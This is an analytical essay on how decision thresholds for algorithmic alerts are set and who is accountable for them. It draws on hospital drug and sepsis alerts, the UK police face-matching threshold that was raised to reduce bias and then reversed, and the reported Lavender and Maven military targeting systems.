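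*Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of patient safety practices, found moderately strong evidence that improved or better targeted drug alerts reduce both medication errors and injuries. The evidence about injuries is limited in some areas. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured clinical outcomes.

Ray and colleagues warn that if clinicians ignore an alert because they underestimate the danger, showing it less often may do less good than making the danger clearer, and may leave some patients without a warning. A hospital therefore needs to know why its staff reject correct alerts before it changes the threshold.

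### Who chooses the settings

Prescribers rarely choose the threshold for the alerts they receive. At the hospital in the 2018 study, a company called First Databank supplied the logic for drug alerts, and the record system's vendor supplied the list of reasons for overriding them. A doctor who picked a reason from the list could not add a comment. One option, "Inaccurate warning", might have helped the hospital identify which alerts to fix, but doctors chose it for only 268 of 26,501 overrides. The hospital also did not routinely use the answers to adjust its alerts. Doctors could have done more by correcting patients' records. Many of the allergy alerts they called inaccurate came from mistaken or outdated entries, but staff corrected only one of those entries during the patient's stay.

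For sepsis, the hospital chooses the threshold, often starting from the developer's suggestion. This choice greatly affects precision. CAP Today reported that in Epic's own results, precision was 16 per cent at a threshold of 4 per cent and 50 per cent at a threshold of 40 per cent. A meta-analysis of Epic's models concluded that hospitals "must carefully tailor models and operating points", and Epic said this matched its guidance to customers, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

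The cry wolf effect is well known, so a hospital that chooses a very lenient threshold can foresee that staff will start to ignore its alerts. It can also see this happening across thousands of orders, while each doctor sees only their own. The hospital should therefore bear much of the responsibility for the habit. A doctor who dismisses a clear warning of a life-threatening allergy is still responsible for that decision, but the hospital can't treat it as an isolated lapse if it showed the same doctor hundreds of worthless warnings that month.

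The medication safety committee at one urban medical centre found that prescribers accepted very few alerts, 5.3 per cent in the months before the change, and that other hospitals showed far fewer alerts. It recommended limiting interaction alerts to severe cases and dropping those for interactions of intermediate severity. The share of orders that triggered any alert then fell from 25.6 to 16.0 per cent. If an intermediate interaction later harmed a patient there, the doctor would have received no warning to override, and the committee would have to explain why there was none.

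## Can the organisation that benefits be trusted with the setting? Police face matching in Britain

A hospital that shows too many useless alerts wastes its own doctors' time, which gives it a reason to raise the threshold. Police forces looking for suspects have less reason to, because they gain from every correct lead, while most of the harm from a wrong one falls on a stranger who may never learn why the police came. People who want an outside authority to control thresholds expect an organisation in this position to choose whatever suits it, while those who would leave the choice to the deployer expect it to choose responsibly if it has to answer for the results. A British case partly tests these expectations, because police chiefs raised a face-matching threshold to reduce bias and lowered it again a month later.

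### A month at the higher threshold

An officer with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop camera or a phone, can search for similar faces among the roughly 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the software, which Cognitec makes. A search has two settings: the maximum number of faces it may return and the similarity threshold a face must reach to be returned.

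Jones later told Parliament that the Home Office had received draft findings in March 2024 that showed a potential bias. Police chiefs learned in September that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches when the picture showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent, and forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The council reversed its decision the next month. In documents that Liberty Investigates and the Guardian obtained, the council acknowledged that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the bias, but said it had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

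Ministers first heard about the bias in October 2024, the month of the reversal. The Home Office had the final test report by April 2025 and published it that December, 14 months after the reversal. At 25,000 searches a month, forces would have run about 350,000 in those 14 months. The Home Office's summary left out the reversal, which the two news organisations revealed about a week after the report was published.

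### What each threshold does

The test results are in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). Using pictures of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, the laboratory searched a database of about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photographs. The volunteer was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent from it in 3,914. The hit rate is the share of the first group that returned the right person, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the second that returned anyone. The last two columns apply these rates to 1,000 searches, assuming that half of the subjects are in the database.

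| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Subjects found (of 500) | Searches returning only strangers (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 460 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 487 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 495 | 14 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 498 | 66 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 499 | 163 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 finds 35 more people and adds 14 searches that return only strangers. Lowering it further to 0.70 finds four more people and adds about 150 such searches. The second step is worthwhile only if failing to find someone is at least 37 times as bad as showing an officer only strangers. The last column also understates how many strangers appear, because one search can return many faces, and a search that finds the right person can return strangers too.

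The overall rates conceal large differences between groups.

| Subject of the search | False-alarm rate at 0.80 | False-alarm rate at 0.70 | Hit rate at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 11.6% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 43.7% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 51.0% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 71.6% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 26.8% | 83.0% |

The figures for Black women come from only 60 volunteers, so their actual false-alarm rate at a threshold of 0.80 could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 15 per cent. Even 5 per cent is more than ten times the rate for Black men. At 0.90, the strictest threshold, the software matched nobody wrongly, but it missed a larger share of Black subjects than of white or Asian ones.

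These two errors affect different people. The laboratory points out that a false match harms someone in the database, not the unknown person in the picture. The person harmed looks like the unknown person and is usually of the same sex and ethnicity. The laboratory also worked out who would appear as the best wrong match at a threshold of 0.70 if searches had the same mix of subjects as arrests. Black women account for about 1 per cent of the arrests it used but would make up 9 per cent of these wrong matches, while white men account for 69 per cent of the arrests and would make up 29 per cent of the wrong matches.

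### Why real searches are harder

On the laboratory's photographs, 0.85 looks like a good compromise, with few misses and a false-alarm rate of no more than 1.2 per cent in any group. But every volunteer's face was in focus and fully visible, with the eyes open and about 200 pixels apart. A shop camera may catch a suspect from above, in poor light and half turned away. Such pictures tend to score lower even against the right person, so a strict threshold would probably miss many more people than the 8 per cent it missed in the test. The laboratory notes that police may need to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images.

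The real database is also about 100 times as large as the one in the test, which gives every search far more chances to find a stranger with a similar face. On the crude assumption that each photograph adds the same independent chance of a false match, a false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent in the test would become about 19 per cent in the full database. Poor pictures and a large database raise the two error rates for different reasons, so nobody can read the real rates from the laboratory's table.

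The fall from 56 to 14 per cent confirms that real searches behave differently. In the example of 1,000 searches, even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 cuts the share that return anyone only from 66 to 46 per cent, whereas the real change removed three-quarters of the results. Most of the results at the lower threshold may have been wrong. If the hit rate at the higher threshold was as good as in the test, only about 15 subjects in every 100 were in the database, and about 41 of the 56 searches that used to return something had returned only strangers. Alternatively, most of the results may have been right, and the higher threshold may have discarded 42 correct matches in every 100 searches because the pictures were poor.

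Whether the police were right to return to the lower threshold depends largely on which explanation is closer to the truth. If it is the first, the lower threshold gained about one correct match for every 34 searches that returned only strangers. If it is the second, it gained 42 correct matches without adding any searches that returned only strangers. A count of searches that returned something can't show which is closer. The chiefs' council could have tested this by running a few hundred searches at both thresholds, using closed cases in which the police had since identified the suspect.

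Scottish figures give some support to the first explanation. In 2023–24 Police Scotland got 57 matches or leads from 3,813 searches of the same database (1.5 per cent), according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. That figure probably counts only results that staff thought worth pursuing, so it is not directly comparable with the 56 per cent. Still, unless Scottish searches are very unusual, it seems unlikely that most searches were returning the right person.

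### The argument over going back

The forces had a respectable case. Some of the faces the software no longer returned may have belonged to violent offenders. If officers review every match carefully, as the Home Office says they do, a wrong match takes an operator a few minutes to reject, while a missed match could leave a rapist free. The forces could also point out that they knew of no wrongful arrest.

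Critics replied that the forces had considered only their own losses. Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Liberty Investigates that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He added that wrong matches also waste police time. Speaking for the police and crime commissioners who oversee local forces, Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025) accepted in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but called that "more by luck than design".

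The complaints that reached the chiefs could only come from the police. A detective notices at once when a search finds no match, and can object to headquarters. If officers question a woman because her face resembles a suspect's, she may not know that software was involved, and if they soon let her go, she will not appear in any count of wrongful arrests. Users of alerts tend to react strongly to false alarms, but these users asked for a more lenient setting, presumably because a wrong match does them little harm.

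Pressure for more leads also came from outside the forces. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that in 2025 the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search the available databases before closing any investigation. Doing this would help solve some neglected cases, but it would probably also lead to more searches with poor pictures or of people who are not in the database, so a smaller share of the results would be correct at any given threshold.

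The chiefs took the bias seriously enough to raise the threshold within weeks of learning about it, before anyone outside had complained. But they reversed the change almost as quickly, apparently without finding out how many of the lost leads had been useful.

### Whether the checks were good enough

The decision to go back relied on the people who check the matches. A trained operator first compares the faces and passes on a likely match. An investigating officer then looks at it again and seeks other evidence before acting. The laboratory left these checks out of its test, and the Home Office's summary gives no figure for how many wrong matches the checks stop.

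How good the checks have to be depends on the threshold. In the example, 163 searches return only strangers at a threshold of 0.70. If the checks together stop 95 per cent of these, officers pursue the wrong person about eight times. At 0.80, the checks would need to stop only 40 per cent of such searches to achieve the same result. The operator only compares the same two faces again, so most of the protection has to come from the officer's search for other evidence.

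The inspectorate reported on this in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which follows the Guardian's coverage, quotes the inspectors as finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". RFR is retrospective facial recognition, the search of stored photographs. Some investigators did not make enough enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. Some users also searched with blurred pictures or pictures containing several faces.

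These findings contradict the assurance that officers always look for other evidence. The Home Office had said in December 2025 that the police had already reissued training and guidance to remind staff of the checks, but the inspectors still found investigators who did not know the basic rule. The findings don't show that the checks usually fail, though. "Some investigators" could mean a handful or a third, and the inspectors' remarks don't show how often the checks catch a wrong match.

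Police forces ran 291,341 retrospective face searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 per cent returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026) by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software and took the figures from the inspection. That is about 215,000 searches with possible matches to check. Even if officers acted wrongly after only one in 1,000 of them, that would affect more than 200 people a year.

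The government had asked the inspectorate to examine whether the bias had affected anyone and whether any wrongful arrests had occurred or were likely to have occurred. The inspectors' published remarks describe wrongful identification and arrest as a risk. Actual cases would be difficult to count because police do not always log their use of the software, as CaraComp also reports. Without a record of the search, neither the suspect nor an inspector can trace a police visit back to a wrong match, so the absence of reported wrongful arrests is weaker evidence that the checks work.

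The data regulator's audits found similar weaknesses in how forces manage the technology. In August 2026 the ICO published the results for five forces and made 107 recommendations. The forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that compliance was better for live cameras than for searches of stored photographs.

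### Live cameras, where the threshold is public

Some organisations that use live cameras publish the threshold for each deployment. A government release, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, lists a three-day operation at the Welsh ferry port of Holyhead. One camera compared 2,038 faces with a watchlist of 1,942 people at a threshold of 0.64 and produced no alerts. An outsider can calculate from these figures that the true rate of false alerts could still be as high as about one in 680, but can't tell whether the camera missed anyone on the watchlist.

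In London, where the figures are larger, the Metropolitan Police had 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. The ten wrong alerts amount to 0.0003 per cent of the faces scanned, which implies more than three million faces. They were 0.5 per cent of the alerts, so an officer who receives an alert has good reason to take it seriously. Neither percentage covers wanted people the system failed to flag. A very strict threshold would produce equally impressive figures while letting most wanted people pass.

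Errors are easier to count in live face matching than in searches of stored photographs. The live watchlist contains thousands of people rather than millions, so chance resemblances are much rarer. An officer also usually approaches the person within minutes and finds out who they are, so a wrong alert is recorded as a mistake. An operator searching stored photographs can discard a wrong face without anyone learning whose it was.

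A wrong live alert can still do harm. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime, told Liberty Investigates that officers detained him for 30 minutes after a wrong match, until he proved his identity. He brought a legal case against the Metropolitan Police.

Outsiders have been able to challenge the live figures because the police published some of them. When the Metropolitan Police said that a study supported its claim to use the cameras without bias, an academic objected that the sample was too small, as The Guardian's *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition* (2025) reports. Errors are so rare that even a large difference between groups is hard to detect. The Metropolitan Police also said that a trial of street cameras in Croydon scanned almost half a million faces with one false alert, but Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition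 technology growing rapidly* notes that the force had not released the full evaluation.

Essex Police had published its threshold and an explanation, but this did not make its system fair. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that researchers found the cameras significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnic groups, and that the force stopped using them. The cameras stayed off while Essex dealt with the problem, whereas the police went on searching the national database after learning of its bias. The public learned of the pause from the regulator, the ICO, in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

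### A responsible body that outsiders could not question

It was always clear who had authority over the national database's threshold. The chiefs' council ordered the increase and withdrew it, and the Home Office had bought the software and commissioned the test. A rule that only required a named body to be responsible would have been met throughout, but the people who might have held that body to account did not know there was anything to ask about.

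The ICO was in regular contact with the Home Office and the police, but it learned of the bias only about a week before the public did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing that we had not previously been told about this". The people whose photographs were in the database had even less chance to object. The police and crime commissioners complained that nobody had shared the findings with the communities affected or with leading organisations in the field.

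Readers can use the laboratory's published table to judge the threshold only if they know which row applies, and the Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Liberty Investigates which threshold was in use. The Home Office's summary says that, at the operational setting, the software returned the true match in more than 99 per cent of test searches where there was one to find, but it omits the false-alarm rate. Readers have to work that out from the table. The hit rate there reaches 99 per cent at 0.80, so the threshold must have been about 0.80 or lower. At 0.80 the false-alarm rate for Black women was 9.9 per cent, and it rises steeply at lower thresholds.

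Keeping the threshold secret also makes later figures hard to interpret. If 74 per cent of searches returned a possible match in the year to March 2026, compared with 56 per cent before the brief change in 2024, the police may have lowered the threshold further or used better pictures, or the two figures may count searches of different databases. It is difficult to think of a good reason to withhold the threshold. A burglar gains nothing from knowing that a face must score 0.80, and operators of live cameras publish their thresholds.

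The statutory framework that the Home Office promised in November 2026 could require forces to disclose each threshold, its error rates for each group and the reason for any change. If that duty had existed in 2024, the chiefs could still have lowered the threshold, but they would have had to publish the fall from 56 to 14 per cent alongside the difference in false alarms between Black and white women. Somebody would then have asked how many of the lost leads were correct.

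The Home Office has since bought software from another company, Idemia, and says police *can* use it at settings with no significant difference between groups. Jones has similarly said that systems the Home Office funds must generally be tested so that police can run them at settings with negligible bias. Neither statement commits the police to using those settings. The old software could also run with much less bias, and did so for one month in 2024.

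## Can responsibility for a threshold be traced afterwards? Accounts of military targeting

Journalists eventually found out who had raised and lowered the British face-matching threshold, and in which months. Holding someone responsible for a threshold requires at least that information. It is especially hard to get in military targeting, because armies keep most of the records secret and many of the people with the most reason to complain have died.

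### What the officers described

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call reported that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to choose people to bomb in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies mainly on accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023.

According to these officers, Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. It scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It had learned the characteristics of known members and looked for the same characteristics in everyone else.

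About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the system's lists without looking at the intelligence behind them. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. A senior officer the magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that it was a man, since the armed groups have no women. He described himself as having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". If he approved nearly every man on the list, his share of the outcome would also be close to zero by Douer and Meyer's measure.

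Listening for a male voice can catch an error only when the person using the phone is not male. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man, and even a conscientious listener would miss these.

The threshold also changed. When there were too few targets, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors were shouting for more. He still defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. But that argument is much weaker if angry people can lower the threshold when they run out of targets.

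### What the Israeli military says

The Israeli military (IDF) published a reply to The Guardian, which had covered the same allegations. The IDF denies using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It says that what the reporters called a system is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and that the people in it are not confirmed targets. It also says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own further restrictions, and that commanders assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm separately for each strike. The IDF rejects outright the claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

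| Question | Anonymous officers | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | A system that scores nearly everyone in Gaza | A database that combines intelligence sources |
| What does an entry mean? | Staff treated it almost as an order | The person is not a confirmed target |
| What review follows? | About 20 seconds, to check that the target is a man | An independent examination by an analyst |
| What is the threshold? | It moved with the demand for targets | No threshold mentioned |
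| How often is it wrong? | About 10 per cent of the people marked | No figure given |

Some of this conflict is about words, since a database can hold scores. The denial that the army predicts who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of an Israeli military AI centre, identified only as "Col. Yoav". He described a tool that ranks people by their likeness to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He was speaking before the war, about a tool the army had first used in 2021, and he stressed that people make the decisions. His words show that the army had such a system and that someone set its threshold, but not what the threshold was in October 2023 or how carefully anyone checked the results.

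The IDF's reply mostly describes what its directives require of the review and gives no evidence of whether analysts followed them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the IDF's systems.

### Reconciling the accounts

Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, argues that both accounts may be right, since the IDF describes what the tools were for and how targeting is supposed to work, while the officers describe what people did under pressure. On his reading, Lavender began as an aid to analysts and became a way of validating targets. He notes that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second review.

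Elliott also cites the Israeli air force's announcement that it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of bombing, or 36 an hour. He guesses that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at a time, which would have given each about 17 minutes per target. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied under the article that not every target needs a lawyer's review, that legal review of every file is often impossible in large-scale combat, and that Elliott had trusted unnamed sources too readily.

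The dates are another problem for Elliott's argument. The officers said that the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, so the pace of the first 100 hours can't be evidence of how staff reviewed those lists. The officers' accounts are also not fully consistent. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, so it would have been ending at about the time the approval came. Errors of memory could easily explain the difference, but a court would need to know which strikes came after the approval and at what threshold.

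It would also need to know who made the decision, and the accounts suggest several candidates. Col. Yoav's use of "we" suggests that the technical staff made it. B. describes officers who used a lower threshold because their superiors demanded targets. Someone more senior must have approved the automatic use of the lists. Another officer said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when targets were at home, "totally of my own accord". In retrospect, he thought this had been a serious decision, and he said that such decisions were not made at high levels.

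### What 10 per cent wrong would mean

The officers' 10 per cent is the share of flags that were wrong, so it implies a precision of 90 per cent. If 3,700 of 37,000 flags were wrong, Lavender's false-alarm rate, the share of non-militants in Gaza whom it flagged, was only about 0.16 per cent. A rate of 1 per cent, which would be good for many recommenders, would have produced more than 22,000 wrong flags.

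The rate of 0.16 per cent looks small partly because it is a share of the whole population. About three-quarters of the population were women and children, most of whom would have been easy to rule out. If all 3,700 wrong flags were adult men, Lavender flagged about one in 140 of the men who were not militants.

Estimating the effect of a lower threshold also requires the number of militants. Al Jazeera's *Did Israel know over 80 percent of those it killed in Gaza* reports that an internal Israeli database listed 47,653 active fighters in 2025. The table uses that number and assumes that scores follow bell curves. The table is an illustration because nobody has published Lavender's thresholds.

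| | 37,000 flags, 10% wrong | A lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Militants flagged | 33,300 (70%) | 38,100 (80%) |
| Other people flagged | 3,700 | 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 10% | 21% |
| Chance that someone exactly at the threshold is a militant | 58% | 31% |

Lowering the threshold in this example adds 4,800 militants and 6,200 other people. A sample taken at the first threshold would include none of the people added by the second. The officers don't say which threshold the army used for its sample. If that threshold was stricter than the one that later produced 37,000 names, more than 10 per cent of those names were probably wrong.

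### Who counts as a militant

B. said the number of people marked "depends on where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". At times the army used a broader definition, and the system began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He thought this made the system more likely to flag civilians whose communications resembled theirs.

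The definition acts as a second threshold, and it is less visible than the first because it appears in the software only as a label on past cases. If a tenth of the 33,300 people counted as correct flags were police or civil defence staff whom the law protects, the number of wrong flags would rise from 3,700 to about 7,000, or 19 per cent of all flags, with no change to the scores or the cut-off.

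The sample check could not have exposed this error if the checkers used the same loose definition as the training data. According to the officers, the checkers looked for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's civil government. The IDF replied that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets, as are people who take a direct part in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reads the law more narrowly and counts as members only people whose continuous function is to fight. Lawyers could therefore disagree about whether it was an error to flag a cook employed by the armed wing. Whoever chose the definition helped determine the error rate, perhaps without seeing a score.

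### Doubt and verification

The main treaty on this subject is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Article 50 requires an attacker who is in doubt about whether someone is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are not civilians. Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards both rules as customary law that binds every state.

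Neither rule gives a number. If any doubt ruled out an attack, soldiers could hardly ever attack, and Britain has said that it understands the rule to apply only to substantial doubt that remains after a proper assessment. Requiring certainty would therefore be too strict, but a batch that is 90 per cent correct doesn't automatically meet the rule, because the rule protects each person. In the example above, someone exactly at the first threshold has a 42 per cent chance of not being a militant, even though nine flags in ten are correct. Someone exactly at the lower threshold probably isn't a militant. It is difficult to see how an attacker who knew only the score could claim to have no substantial doubt.

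If everyone above the cut-off becomes a target, the first threshold implies that killing a wrongly flagged person is about 1.4 times as bad as leaving a militant alive, and the lower threshold implies that it is less than half as bad. Neither ratio includes harm to the wrongly flagged person's family, although the officers said that the army usually bombed people at home. Two of them also said that the army permitted the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The IDF denies that it sets such limits by category.

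The word "feasible" gives an army more discretion. States generally take it to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. An officer who sees a rocket crew about to fire can't spend an hour on research, and one source argued that "in war, there is no time to incriminate every target". But the same sources said junior militants mattered little, and one called them "garbage targets". An army can more easily delay an attack on someone like that at home.

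Reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. At an hour each, 100 analysts working 12-hour days would need about a month. The workload depends on the threshold, so an army that sets it too low for its analysts to keep up has itself made proper verification infeasible. It could raise the threshold until its staff can verify everyone flagged. This would leave some militants unexamined, but the duty to verify applies to the people an army attacks, and no rule obliges it to attack everyone it lawfully could.

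### Could a commander answer for the cut-off?

Military law already allows superiors of the person who approves a strike to be held responsible for it. An officer who orders an unlawful attack is directly responsible. Under the doctrine of *command responsibility*, a commander is also responsible for crimes by subordinates if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) says individual criminal responsibility and command responsibility continue to apply when forces use AI.

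An officer who authorised a cut-off and told staff to treat the results as an order might be responsible under either doctrine. The sample check would be evidence for both sides, because it shows that the army tried to measure the system's errors before relying on it, but also that whoever read the result knew to expect about one wrong flag in ten. At that error rate, the chance that 100 strikes would all hit the right kind of person is about one in 38,000.

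A prosecutor would struggle to prove intent. Attacking civilians is a war crime when the attacker means to do it, but an honest mistake about one person is not a crime, and the officer could say that every target was probably a militant. The prosecutor would reply that the officer knew the policy would kill civilians, even without knowing which ones. The statute of the International Criminal Court treats a consequence as intended if the person knows that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo. No international court appears to have ruled on a statistical cut-off, so it is uncertain which argument would win.

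Whatever the law requires, the case would need evidence. The record of a threshold described earlier would help, but a court would also have to connect it to a particular death. For each strike it would need:

- the target's score, the threshold in force at that hour and the name of the officer who authorised it
- the definition of a militant used in training and in the sample check
- what the reviewer opened, and for how long
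- what the army later learned about the person it killed.

Israel may hold some of this evidence. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that the database of fighters attaches a specific piece of intelligence to each person the army is sure it has killed. Investigators with access could compare those entries with Lavender's flags. The 83 per cent in the title also counts bystanders and people killed in strikes unrelated to Lavender, so it is not an error rate for the system.

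Without such records, the easiest person to blame would be the analyst who had 20 seconds and checked the target's sex, which would make that analyst a moral crumple zone.

### What is public about Maven

The best documented system elsewhere is Maven, which the US military has developed since 2017. Its algorithms find objects in images and video. Its main platform, built by Palantir, puts them on a map with other intelligence and helps match targets to weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, has confirmed that his command uses AI but says humans make the final decisions to strike, according to CFR's *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*.

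A few error rates are public, but most are old. Just Security reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its rate fell to 30 per cent in snow. More than half of Maven's early detections were wrong, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson that Kraus (2026) reviews in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. Manson warned in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) that early cases do not represent today's algorithms. None of these accounts gives an operating threshold, an override rate or a catch rate.

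The public accounts also don't give the time that anyone spends reviewing a recommendation. One officer told Manson about agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A research report quoted by C4ISRNET describes the goal as helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If a team of 20, the size of one targeting cell that used Maven, divided those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. But a tactical decision isn't necessarily a strike.

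In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026, US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets, ten times as many as they could process before Maven. That number doesn't show how many people checked the targets or for how long. In the same period, a missile hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, mainly children. Nobody has publicly attributed that strike to an AI error, and Just Security cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence.

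An earlier case shows how a correct detection can still lead to a wrongful death. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, but somebody still had to decide that the people in it were enemies. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two of the three men inside and cost the third an arm. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

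It can be impossible to establish even whether AI was involved in a strike. In February 2024 a US strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Schuyler Moore, US Central Command's chief technology officer, said at the time that computer vision had helped to find targets for that night's strikes. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports the command's answers when asked whether AI had caused the error. The command first said that there was no indication of AI at any point in the targeting, and then that it had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore meant. The military had accepted that it killed al-Rawi and had written to his family, but it can't identify who set the threshold if it can't tell whether a recommender flagged the target.

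American senators proposed several remedies in 2026. A bill by Adam Schiff would require a named commander to be accountable for each engagement "or class of engagements", and one by Mark Kelly would require the military to keep records of targeting decisions. Elissa Slotkin's bill would let the defence secretary waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons only if their error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators. Just Security objects that the bills contain little on what the military must keep to reconstruct a decision made with AI.

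Slotkin's test would not limit the total harm, since a system that has the same error rate as a human but finds ten times as many targets also makes ten times as many errors. Schiff's wording comes closest to addressing the threshold, because setting a cut-off authorises a whole class of engagements at once.
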